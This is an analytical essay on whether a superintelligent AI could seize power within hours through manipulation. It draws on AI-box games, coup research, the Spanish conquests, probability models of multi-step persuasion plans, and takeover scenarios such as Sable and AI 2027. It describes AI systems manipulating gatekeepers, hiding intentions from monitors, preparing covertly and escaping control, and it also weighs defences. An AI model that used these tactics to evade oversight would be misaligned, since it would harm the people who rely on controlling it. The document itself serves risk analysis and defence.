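The most obvious defence is to require more than one person to approve access. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of persuading any one engineer, and each engineer judges independently. If any of ten engineers can open the connection alone, the system has an 89 percent chance of persuading at least one. If two particular engineers must both agree, its chance is 4 percent. In practice, their judgments may not be independent. If the second engineer trusts the first, doesn't really check, and approves 70 percent of the requests that the first approves, the chance rises to 14 percent.

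Yudkowsky's protocol suggests games with a committee of gatekeepers. In one version, the AI can talk to each member secretly, and any member can report the conversation to the others. That would be much closer to the situation in a real company. Yudkowsky had no time to run these versions and left them to others.

Gatekeepers can also protect themselves by verifying claims without going through the system, for example by phoning the manager supposedly behind a request. During the July incident, a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. The game doesn't allow this kind of independent check, since the AI player supplies all the results. But verification only helps with claims that someone can check before acting, and a promise about how the system will behave next year is much harder to check.

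Forewarning seems to help when it is specific. Everybody who plays gatekeeper knows that the AI will try to get out, and some lose anyway. The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in a five-hour game had read Tuxedage's earlier posts, guessed that the attack would depend on a script and on surprise, and disrupted it. The gatekeeper thought there was a large chance they would have lost without the posts. Staff facing a new superintelligence would have no such posts to read, and if it had improved overnight, they might not even know that it would try to get out.

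A gatekeeper can also stop weighing the arguments. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* proposed answering everything with some version of "that may well be so, but I won't let you out". Another said they would tell a real AI that its idea sounded plausible, then think about it overnight and ask other people. Either policy would probably defeat a takeover that had to finish within hours. But these policies suit someone whose only job is to control access. An engineer who uses the system to fix urgent faults can't put off every suggestion until the next day, and the company probably bought the system to avoid such delays.

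### Easier gatekeepers

People tend to become less careful about requests they approve routinely. If an engineer has approved 300 requests from an assistant and every one was fine, the next one is unlikely to get much scrutiny. The system wouldn't need a brilliant argument to get it approved, and might not need any argument.

A gatekeeper's attachment to the AI could matter more than the AI's skill at debate. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI, and never to play against a friend, who will know them better and be harder to refuse. pinkgothic, who knew the gatekeeper to be compassionate, chose to play a gentle prisoner, partly because the role was easy to play sincerely. In *abramdemski's Shortform*, abramdemski worries that someone at a leading AI company could fall for a model and try to smuggle it out or spread it. A new system would probably have to inherit such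 a bond from an earlier model with the same name and manner.

Some gatekeepers might agree with the system, believing that it is conscious and that confining it is cruel, or that it would run things better than people do. A commenter on pinkgothic's account wrote that, whatever any one person would do, "someone would" let out a seemingly sentient AI that wasn't obviously evil. Checking the facts does little to stop such people, who may have the facts right, and a warning about manipulation may sound like prejudice to them. Requiring a second person's approval still helps, unless that person also agrees with the system.

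A gatekeeper would only have to stay persuaded long enough to grant access. The gatekeeper who lost an AI-box game to Tuxedage in 2013 no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over, and described the episode as a sort of phase. Changing one's mind afterwards does no harm in a game, but a real engineer who did so the next morning might no longer be able to close the connection.

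## When influence becomes power

The fourth premise is that compliance, whether from one person or from thousands, gives the system power that other people can't take back. This premise is necessary because a system that has talked an engineer into opening a connection doesn't yet rule anyone.

### Influence, control and power

The system has influence over a person when that person does what it wants. Control of an institution goes further, because the institution's members carry out decisions they had no part in. If the system controls a bank's payments office, a clerk who has never communicated with it will release money because the instruction came from the usual desk. To count as power in the sense relevant here, that control must also last after people discover it.

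In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests a way to date the start of such power. He counts a people as conquered once they no longer have a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. By this test, a system could hold irreversible power while shops stayed open and elections went ahead. But it would have gained nothing lasting from a day of chaos if its owners could still switch it off that evening.

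Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the state of the world, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler might have to withstand every later attack.

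Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Catastrophic here means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. A system could have this advantage without being superintelligent if it were good enough at one dangerous thing.

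Causing a catastrophe is easier than taking power, and persuasion might be enough to do it quickly. Sotala notes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. A system that talked that person into it might cause a catastrophe within an hour, but the war would probably also destroy the power stations and data centres the system ran on, leaving it unable to take over. Threatening a war might win the system some concessions, but only while the person with the authority stayed persuaded and in command.

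### Four cases

If one employee obeys the system, it can do whatever that employee's permissions allow until a colleague notices and suspends the account, which might take minutes. The system usually gains only influence this way. It gains more if the employee can do something irreversible, such as copying it to computers outside the company. Even then, it has a better chance of surviving but still has to gain power.

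A head of government might rely on the system's advice. Sotala calls a similar arrangement "confined but effectively in control" and imagines a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. This can amount to control of an institution. But the adviser needs a record of good advice, which a new system doesn't have unless it inherits the record of an earlier version. Its influence also depends on the leader's position. A cabinet can revolt, a court can block an order, officials can delay carrying it out, and the leader can lose an election or start listening to someone else.

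A system with money could pay many people to work for it. At $200 a day each, 10,000 workers would cost $2 million a day, and none of them would need to know who was paying or what the others were doing. They might rent buildings, move equipment and register companies. Such dispersed work is hard to spot, so it is useful for preparation, but it is a weak source of power. Most of the workers would stop within days if banks froze the accounts, and few would fight the police for an anonymous employer.

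The clearest case of power is a system that controls weapons or machines that need no human help. It has no helpers who could be persuaded to stop, so its opponents would have to destroy the machines, cut off their supplies or defeat them with other machines. This condition is hard to meet. Armed drones don't meet it if people have to charge their batteries and replace their rotors, and a data centre with two days of generator fuel can run independently for only two days.

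Only the independent machines clearly meet this standard. But the standard may be too strict, because some dictators have ruled for decades without an army that worked without people. The people around a dictator obey largely because they expect everyone else to obey. A system that could create that expectation might turn influence into power without any machines, and there is a good deal of evidence about how quickly this can happen.

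### Backing the winner

Military coups are the best evidence for a rapid seizure of power. For *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He argues that a coup is mainly a coordination problem, because each officer wants to be on the winning side, and which side wins depends on what the other officers do. People often think of a coup instead as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

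Suppose a country has 100 military commanders. Ten will join a coup whatever happens, 30 will never join, and 60 will join if they believe that at least half of the commanders are taking part. If those 60 know that only ten have joined, they stay out and the coup fails. If they believe a false report that 55 have joined, they join too, and the coup has 70 supporters, more than the report claimed.

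The lie works if 40 of the 60 waverers believe it, because the total then reaches 50 and the remaining 20 join once they find out. One commander who makes a phone call to check the claim could decide who governs the country, because if only 39 believe it, the total is 49 and the waverers go home when they learn the real number.

The historian Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They considered their own interests and their soldiers' safety, and backed the side that seemed more likely to win. This makes persuasion much easier, because the system would only have to convince officers that resistance had already failed. The officers wouldn't have to believe that the system deserved to rule, or even that its plan was good.

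The general public may hardly matter either. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed overwhelming opposition to military rule. Singh disagreed, and the reviewer now accepts that the argument was mistaken. So although the difficulty of getting millions of voters' attention limits today's AI persuaders, it might not protect a country from a system that concentrated on a hundred commanders.

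Coups can be very fast. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* (Hale, 2018) describes how the plotters of the Turkish coup of 27 May 1960 took the strategic points in Ankara in the early hours and announced their takeover on the radio at 4.36 a.m. They arrested the prime minister later that day. The head of the armed forces opposed them, so this was not simply an army following its usual orders. The plotters gained control of a state within about a day, with far less force than they would have needed to fight the whole army.

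Expectations can defeat a coup just as quickly. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Orbach reports Singh's argument that Yeltsin's side won by spreading false reports that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh also cites the Spanish coup of 1981, which King Juan Carlos defeated by condemning it on television in military uniform.

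### What plotters have that a new system lacks

The Turkish plotters of 1960 were mostly middle-ranking officers, but they had recruited four generals before the coup and had troops to send to the radio station. A system created overnight would start with no generals on its side and no troops.

Coups succeed more often when higher-ranking officers lead them. Hale reports Singh's calculation that coups led by generals have succeeded almost 70 percent of the time, compared with just over 40 percent for majors and colonels and under 30 percent for lower ranks. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorts 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite. Elite leaders succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, and other leaders in 29 percent. Senior officers may also be better at judging when to try, so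 their rank might not explain the whole gap. Still, when a general says the army has changed sides, people believe it partly because a general is in a position to know.

A system could impersonate a general by faking a face and a voice, but the fake might not persuade other officers. In Singh's account, a general's public appearance works because officers reason that a general wouldn't risk it without good reason to expect success. The maker of a fake risks almost nothing, so once officers suspect that the broadcast might be fake, they can infer very little from it. The real general can also appear on another channel and deny it.

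Private messages have a different weakness. To coordinate, each commander has to hear the news and also know that the others have heard it. Singh argues that Twitter spreads information well but privately, whereas everyone watching a national broadcast knows that everyone else is watching too. A system that phoned a hundred commanders separately would still have to convince each one that the others had received and accepted the same message.

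Broadcasts are less decisive than they used to be. The Turkish coup plotters of July 2016 took over the state broadcaster and had a newsreader announce their success in an anonymous statement, which Singh thinks lacked credibility. President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone and a private channel that the plotters had failed to shut down in time. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup collapsed. A system that could break into many channels at once would do better than soldiers holding one studio, but much of its success would then come from hacking rather than social manipulation.

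There are also claims that people won't believe, or won't act on even if they do. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, Orbach writes, the conspirators told other officers that the whole army had joined them. This had some effect for a few hours, until the radio announced that Hitler was alive and the claim no longer sounded credible. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers began to lean their way. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and nobody important could keep supporting the rebels. Orbach concludes that Singh gives too little weight to ideology and to civilian leaders.

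Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, also doubts that control of information is as central as Singh thinks. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the message and confused senior officers, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway. She adds that a convincing message may depend on existing conditions, such as an army that no longer sees the government as legitimate. A new superintelligence could exploit such conditions where they existed, but it could hardly create them within hours.

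An AI that openly tried to rule would have an even harder time, since most officers would presumably not expect their colleagues to support it. It would therefore need a human front, such as an ambitious general who thinks the AI is only helping. If the coup succeeded, the general would be in charge, and the AI would again be an adviser whose influence depends on one person.

A successful coup does not necessarily mean lasting power. Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days. The Turkish officers who took power in 1960 dissolved their own regime in November 1961. A coup also takes over only one country, leaving every other government with its armed forces intact and good reason to be alarmed. Past coups support an important part of the premise, that control of a state can change hands within hours, but they are not evidence that anyone could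 secure irreversible power over the world that way.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Spain's conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires looks like a better precedent for lasting power, because nobody drove the Spaniards out in time to save either empire. Kokotajlo (2020) uses the conquest in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that a small AI could take over the world without magical technology or irresistible arguments.

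Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people that he knew very little about. He was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. He found allies among people who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers, got a meeting with the emperor by promising he came in peace, and seized him in an ambush.

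Kokotajlo grants that weapons mattered but doesn't think they explain everything. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have lacked the Spaniards' experience of this kind of conquest. Pizarro had even interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had heard nothing about what happened to the Aztecs, so they let him past their defences and walked into his ambush unarmed. Kokotajlo argues that an AI with a similar advantage in strategy might also win by setting people against one another. The conflict might be between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, and the advisers might be in charge by the end.

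Historians and readers have raised several objections, including the role of disease. Smallpox killed an Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, helping to set off a civil war, and spread through Mexico during Cortés's campaign. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Even if only a tenth of several million people survived, there would still be hundreds of thousands, far more than Cortés had. Critics answer that a society that loses most of its people also loses its leaders and its ability to organise, so its strength falls much more than its population.

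The order of events in Mexico somewhat supports Kokotajlo's view. Cortés ruled there for several months before smallpox arrived, and Kokotajlo concludes that Cortés had at least a 10 percent chance of winning without it. A third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, involved neither plague nor civil war. Between 1506 and 1513, with about a thousand soldiers at a time, Afonso largely completed a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. But holding ports is a much smaller achievement than ruling the empires behind them, and the Portuguese had no comparable success in China or Japan.

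Local allies are a more serious problem for the analogy. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, native people were pursuing their own political aims. The Tlaxcalans, who became Cortés's most important allies, had already been thinking about rebelling.

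Cortés's allies had good reasons of their own to fight, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled them too. People who helped an AI defeat a government they hated might make the same mistake. However, Cortés joined an existing conflict, which is easier than persuading contented people to overthrow their rulers. One of Kokotajlo's critics notes that the Spaniards did worse against the Maya, who were already divided into many small states, so capturing a single ruler could not give the Spaniards the whole region.

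The weapons also mattered more than the argument about cunning suggests. After reading further, Kokotajlo ranked horses first among the technologies that helped Cortés, followed by steel armour and steel weapons. The small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory. A system that could only talk would have none of these, and would need to get people with weapons to use them on its behalf.

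The biggest difference is time. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, some 28 months after Cortés landed, or about 20,000 hours. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in a single meeting, but Spanish control of the region was not complete until 1572. Taking an emperor hostage was the quick part in both cases. In Mexico, while Cortés was away, his men massacred nobles at a festival. The city rose against them, and holding the emperor no longer gave them control of his people. Cortés had to fight his way out and come back with an army.

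Modern communications might shorten all this, but they also help the defenders. Eleven years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, the Incas still didn't know how Cortés had taken the city. A government today could hear about an attempted takeover on another continent within minutes.

### When people stop obeying

Power held through other people lasts only while they go on obeying. Some will have second thoughts, as people persuaded in experiments do, and some will find out that the system lied to them. The coordination problem then works in reverse. In the country with 100 commanders, suppose 70 support the coup, 60 of them only because they expect it to win. If 21 of those 60 leave, support falls to 49, and the other 39 have good reason to leave too. Rulers whose support depends on people expecting them to win can therefore look secure until shortly before they fall.

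A human dictator slows defection with police, informers and prisons. An AI could be very good at watching for disloyalty, but it would need people to make the arrests, and they might also be thinking of changing sides. Setting up a reliable secret police force takes longer than a day.

Rivals would try to win back the system's helpers, and they might have AI systems of their own. Even one much weaker than the superintelligence can help a ministry phone every commander, compare their stories and broadcast the results. Exposing a false report that 55 commanders have joined takes less skill than inventing one that all of them will believe. But a weaker rival might have no good answer to an attractive offer that is genuine.

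*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues more broadly that powerful agents with conflicting goals nearly always end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. If so, a world with several strong AI systems might reach an uneasy balance in which none of them rules. The argument assumes that each side is powerful enough to inflict heavy losses in a fight, so it applies poorly to one system that has pulled far ahead of everyone overnight. It applies better if the system's lead is mostly in intelligence and people still hold nearly all the weapons.

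Rivals could also make an early takeover attempt more likely. Sotala points out that an AI with only a slim chance of success might act at once if it expected another AI to get there first. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance today and would have a 60 percent chance after a month of preparation, but there is a 95 percent chance that a rival will act in the meantime and shut it out. Its chance of success if it waits is then only 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percent, so it does better to try now. *Cortés AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* adds that a group of AIs with human allies might strike sooner because those allies make it stronger. Rushed attempts are usually less well prepared, but several failed ones could still kill a great many people, which is one reason Sotala wanted a category below world domination.

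### Manipulation as a bridge

Defenders of the claim can accept nearly all of this and reply that the system needs people to obey it only until it has something better. A summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence* (2020), describes a takeover in four phases. The AI first depends on its programmers, then improves itself, then prepares in secret and hides its intentions so that they don't shut it down, and finally acts openly. On this view, it doesn't matter that persuaded people are unreliable in the long run.

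The reply strongly answers the objection that persuasion fades. But it changes what the claim is about, and how much depends on what the system gains while its influence lasts.

Suppose the system talks a technician into giving it a network connection, breaks into banks, and uses the money to have factories build machines that can run without people. The conversation might take ten minutes, but the manufacturing might take several years. Manipulation was only one of many things the plan needed, along with others as ordinary as electricity, so it would be odd to say that the system gained power through social manipulation within hours.

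Suppose a country has already built an automated force that can supply and repair itself, and three officers hold the codes. The system persuades them to hand over the codes in an afternoon and locks everyone else out. Persuasion is the decisive step here, and the whole takeover could happen within hours, but only because people had spent years building a force that didn't need them. Armed forces today still rely on people to fuel, arm and repair their drones. While that remains true, the system would have to keep its human helpers obedient, or at least unsuspecting, until it had replaced them. The time needed to build those replacements would limit the takeover more than the time needed to persuade people.

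## What could be done in a few hours

The fifth premise is that the whole takeover, from the first conversation to lasting power, takes only a few hours. The usual reason for believing this is that machines think fast. Testing it also means counting the time people take to read, reply, sleep and travel, because a plan that works through people has to wait for them.

### A time budget

In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional scenario by a group of AI forecasters, a company at one point runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. In one hour, the copies do about 15 million hours of thinking, or 7,500 working years. With that much thinking time, a superintelligence could write a separate plan for every person it needs, prepare an answer to every likely objection, and hold thousands of conversations at once.

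None of this makes people act faster. The volunteers in the persuasion experiments typically spent about 14 minutes in a conversation, and they had set the time aside. An engineer has to notice the message first and may want to check it with a colleague. A committee has to meet, and someone moving equipment has to drive to it. Most people also sleep for about a third of the day.

Suppose a scheme would take a human swindler 100 hours, 60 spent planning and writing and 40 waiting for other people. A machine that thinks ten times as fast would need 46 hours, and one that thinks a million times as fast would still need about 40, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait.

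A system can save some of the waiting by doing several things at once, as long as they don't depend on each other. Here is an invented plan with invented times, all of them fairly generous to the machine:

| Task | People's time | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| A. An engineer reads a request, discusses it and opens a network connection | 45 minutes | – |
| B. A finance clerk checks a payment and releases it | 1½ hours | A |
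| C. Recruits read a job offer, ask questions and accept | 2 hours | A |
| D. The recruits travel to a site and install equipment | 3 hours | B and C |
| E. A committee at another organisation meets and approves the work | 2 hours | A |
| F. A manager checks the results and hands over control of the site | 1 hour | D and E |

Done one after another, these tasks take 10¼ hours. If B, C and E run at the same time, the plan takes 6¾ hours, which is the length of its longest chain (A, C, D, F). Running more copies of the system wouldn't shorten that chain.

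How long the plan takes also depends on when it starts. If the system becomes superintelligent at 2 a.m., the engineer on the night shift can open the connection by 2.45. But the recruits don't wake up until seven, and the clerk and the committee don't start work until nine. The payment goes out at 10.30, the recruits finish at 1.30 in the afternoon, and the manager hands over the site at 2.30. The plan takes 12½ hours, and nearly half of that time is spent waiting for people to wake up or start work.

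The system could look for helpers in countries where it is daytime. This works for jobs that anyone can do from anywhere, but not for a payment that only one particular clerk can release. Night also helps the system, because an engineer alone on shift has fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

All this gives the system control of one site. Gaining power over a country would take much more time, unless somebody had already gathered most of that power in one place.

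### Long chains and many contacts

So far everybody has said yes. If a plan has *n* steps that must all succeed, each with probability *p* and each taking a time *d*, then

chance of success = *p*ⁿ, and total time = *n* × *d*.

A plan with six consecutive steps, each taking two hours and having an 80 percent chance of success, has a 26 percent chance of working in twelve hours. If each step has a 95 percent chance, the overall chance rises to 74 percent, but the plan still takes twelve hours.

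The formula treats the steps as independent, which probably underestimates the system's chances. Every step depends on the same persuasive skill, and nobody knows in advance how good that skill is. Suppose the system is equally likely to have a 95 percent success rate at every step or a 65 percent success rate at every step. The average is still 80 percent, but the chance of completing all six steps is now about 41 percent.

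The system can also improve its odds by trying several people for the same step. If *m* people could each do what it needs and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

With three people at 80 percent each, this comes to over 99 percent. But every extra person is somebody who might raise the alarm. If each of *N* people contacted reports it with probability *q*, the chance of at least one report is

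1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

Even people who agree to help may mention the strange request to someone, so *q* applies to everyone. The table below uses the six-step plan, with an 80 percent chance of persuading each person and a 5 percent chance that each reports the contact. In this calculation, any report ends the plan.

| People tried for each step | Total contacted | Every step succeeds | Nobody reports | Both |
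|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 26% | 74% | 19% |
| 2 | 12 | 78% | 54% | 42% |
| 3 | 18 | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| 4 | 24 | 99% | 29% | 29% |

Contacting a second person for each step more than doubles the chance of success. Beyond two people, the risk that someone reports the contact grows faster than the benefit.

A less persuasive system is much more likely to be reported. If it can win over only one person in five, it has to try 14 people to have about a 96 percent chance of completing a single step. Over six steps, it has to try 84 people, and the chance that none of them reports it is a little over 1 percent. The odds would be even worse if it messaged strangers, given the 1.7 percent reply rate that one campaign reported.

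If *p* is close to 1, the conflict between reaching enough people and staying unnoticed almost disappears. A system that succeeds 99 percent of the time needs only one person for each step and has a 94 percent chance of completing all six. With the same 5 percent risk of a report from each person, its overall chance of success is 69 percent. People persuaded that thoroughly would presumably be less likely to report anything, and if *q* falls to half a percent, the overall chance rises to 91 percent, though the plan still takes twelve hours. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether near-perfect persuasion is possible, and the experiments so far don't come close to showing that it is.

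Speed does give the system some protection that these figures leave out. A report stops the plan only if someone reads it, believes it and acts before the plan is finished, which is the best reason for a manipulator to be quick. When the AI Security Institute's agents misbehaved in July 2026, staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already been going on for days. Similarly, an engineer who mentions a strange request at lunch the next day is too late if the plan finished that morning. A company can therefore make a rushed takeover much harder by having someone on duty at night who reads reports and can switch the system off.

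### Max More's objection

More (1998), in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, makes the same objection on a larger scale. He doubts that the jump to superintelligence would be easy or immediate, but mainly argues that the world would change gradually even if it were, because a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. However quickly it thought, "the speed and viscosity of the rest of the world" would limit how quickly it could make physical or organisational changes. He therefore expects "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which a superintelligence would speed up the economy somewhat as it became part of it, but would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

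More's example is the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades before economists saw much effect on productivity, because companies first had to reorganise the way they worked. More returned to the example in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), complaining that technical forecasts rarely allow for this lag. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly slowed the long-term growth of technology. That is a reasonable answer about decades, but it has no bearing on delays of a few hours, such as a clerk waiting until the office opens to release a payment.

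Another contributor to the 1998 comments compared the effect to resistance in physics. A formula may go to infinity on paper, but real processes always have some resistance, and even a small amount is enough to prevent that. Here the resistance consists of glitches, power failures and people who don't like what is happening.

More's argument is strong against the idea that a superintelligence could transform the economy overnight, but weaker against the idea that one could seize power, which doesn't require anybody to become more productive. Coup plotters have taken over states within a day while almost every organisation in the country carried on as before. Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would force decisions much faster than human institutions can normally handle. A board that needs two days to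 meet can neither approve the system's plan overnight nor discuss how to stop it. But stopping something usually takes fewer people than carrying it out, since one engineer can suspend an account without calling a meeting.

One of the two main replies to More from defenders of the claim is that a superintelligence could choose faster methods. Bostrom's book suggests that it might directly control robots and automated laboratories, or build its own machinery out of molecules. More allows for part of this, since the objection applies "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear" before the superintelligence does.

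The best-known fast route is a plan of Yudkowsky's, which Bostrom retells. The AI designs some proteins, emails an order to a laboratory that makes DNA, and finds someone gullible or willing to do it for money who will mix the contents of the vials the laboratory sends. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. But the faster laboratories advertised a turnaround of 72 hours, so the parcel would take three days to arrive. The plan also depends on an extraordinary feat of engineering, and persuasion plays only a small part. Bostrom remarks that taking power by manipulating politics and financial markets might be unnecessarily slow by comparison.

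The other reply is that the system could let people work at their own pace, so long as they don't know what they are working towards. It would show itself only when it was ready.

### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's picture of a takeover includes a stage of secret preparation like this. *Superintelligence 8* names all four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help to improve itself.
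2. **Recursive self-improvement.** An intelligence explosion follows, during which the system may acquire all the superpowers it didn't already have.
3. **Covert preparation.** The system works out a long-term plan, escapes from human control if it has to, and collects money, computing power and helpers.
4. **Overt implementation.** The system carries out its plan without hiding.

The second phase roughly corresponds to the takeoff, and the takeover happens in the last two. Most people would see only the fourth. If the preparation lasted 200 days and the open part six hours, the takeover time would be at least several months, though anyone who lived through it might well say that the machine took over in an afternoon. By Kokotajlo's test for when a conquest becomes irreversible, people might even have lost their last realistic chance to stop it while everything still looked normal.

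Much of the talk about taking over within hours, and Yudkowsky's remark about everybody falling over dead within seconds, apply better to this last phase than to a whole takeover.

Secret preparation is quite a good answer to More's objection. A factory that takes eight months to build is no obstacle to a system that can wait eight months, and the builders may think it is an ordinary factory. But the takeover would then no longer take hours, and every day of preparation is another day on which someone might find out. If the risk of discovery is 1 percent a day, the chance of staying hidden for 200 days is only about 13 percent. At a tenth of a percent a day, it is 82 percent.

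### How long the published scenarios take

Two detailed scenarios from 2025 show how writers who take the danger very seriously expect a takeover to go. In both, AI progresses rapidly, but the system spends years preparing.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. The story begins much like the overnight scenario. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic leaves Sable running on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on mathematics. Within an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that the company's monitoring no longer works.

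But that night Sable arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will build them into later copies. It doesn't talk anyone into anything. In the morning the engineers are pleased with the results and carry out the training, and a few days later Galvanic releases Sable to its corporate customers. Copies then steal the model and hide it on rented or stolen chips.

In the story, Sable spends two months making money, befriending lonely people and cultivating criminals and lobbyists, then three more sabotaging rival AI projects. It releases a virus that gives people cancer, and makes itself indispensable by designing the treatments. Half a year later, a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots gradually replace the workers. Sable doesn't understand its own mind well enough to make itself superintelligent until three years after leaving the laboratory. It then spends about a week on experiments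 and perhaps another week or so building molecular machines.

Sable therefore gains most of its power before it becomes superintelligent. It is already very capable when it wins over the lobbyists and swindles the elderly, but it mostly uses methods that human criminals and campaigners already use.

*AI 2027* begins with companies automating AI research. Its AI systems become superhuman programmers in March 2027 and fully superintelligent in December. In the ending where the company keeps racing, a system called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials in the American government. The story describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of keeping control. But Agent-5 and its Chinese rival then spend 2028 building weapons, robots and factories, and in 2029 they arrange for a joint successor to replace them both. That successor keeps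 expanding the robot economy and kills almost everyone in mid-2030, most of them within hours.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying extremely well and doesn't rely on irresistible persuasion. AI 2027 leaves open whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, and suggests the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 succeeds because it gives excellent advice, the officials already wanted to believe they could trust it, and they are afraid of falling behind China.

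| Scenario | The first day | When people lose control | When the system acts openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's plan, as Bostrom tells it | The AI orders DNA by email | Not stated | After three days at the very least |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Sable prepares its own retraining | At some point in the first three years | After about three years |
| *AI 2027* | Nothing in particular | Around the month it becomes superintelligent | About two and a half years after that |

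*AI 2027* comes closest to describing a fast takeover, with people losing control within about a month of superintelligence arriving. However, the superintelligence, Agent-5, has a head start because earlier systems had, over a long period, won the company's trust and taken over much of its work, including its computer security.

These are stories, and their timing shows what their authors found plausible or easy to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on their book's website, that they deliberately chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself and got a superintelligence straight away, but they thought readers would find a faster story harder to believe. If Sable had made that leap on the first night, the story would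 have shrunk from three years to a few weeks, spent almost entirely on experiments in molecular engineering.

### Whether pessimists need the hours

Someone can believe that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without believing it would do so in hours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare fighting one to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. They say the only real prediction in their story is its ending, which would be just as final after three years as after three hours.

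Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does need a change that people can't learn from in time. They stress the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and engineers can still correct it, and "after", when a single mistake is fatal. A fast takeoff makes that gap much harder to cross. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of their book, complains that fast takeoff still plays a major part in the story although they do little to justify it. This criticism is fair, but it concerns how fast AI improves, and it would apply equally if the takeover that followed took ten years.

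Multiplying the probabilities of many steps therefore doesn't justify dismissing the wider danger. In his review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses people who put the danger a century away because they expect it to require several slow and uncertain steps. He finds it hard to choose probabilities for those steps that put the chance of disaster within a decade below 5 to 10 percent. Likewise, a 26 percent chance of finishing a plan in twelve hours isn't reassuring if the system can fail unnoticed, wait a month and try another plan.

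### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

Whether a system would try to take over within hours depends partly on what it would lose by waiting. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that discussions of AI risk overlook how much a system that doesn't age could gain by waiting. It could stay hidden and let people become more dependent on it.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but it keeps working through the existing political system because people could probably still "pull the plug". Its successor also waits, because gathering more power makes it more certain of winning. Sable could kill nearly everyone with a virus quite early on, but it waits because it still needs people to mine metals and make chips.

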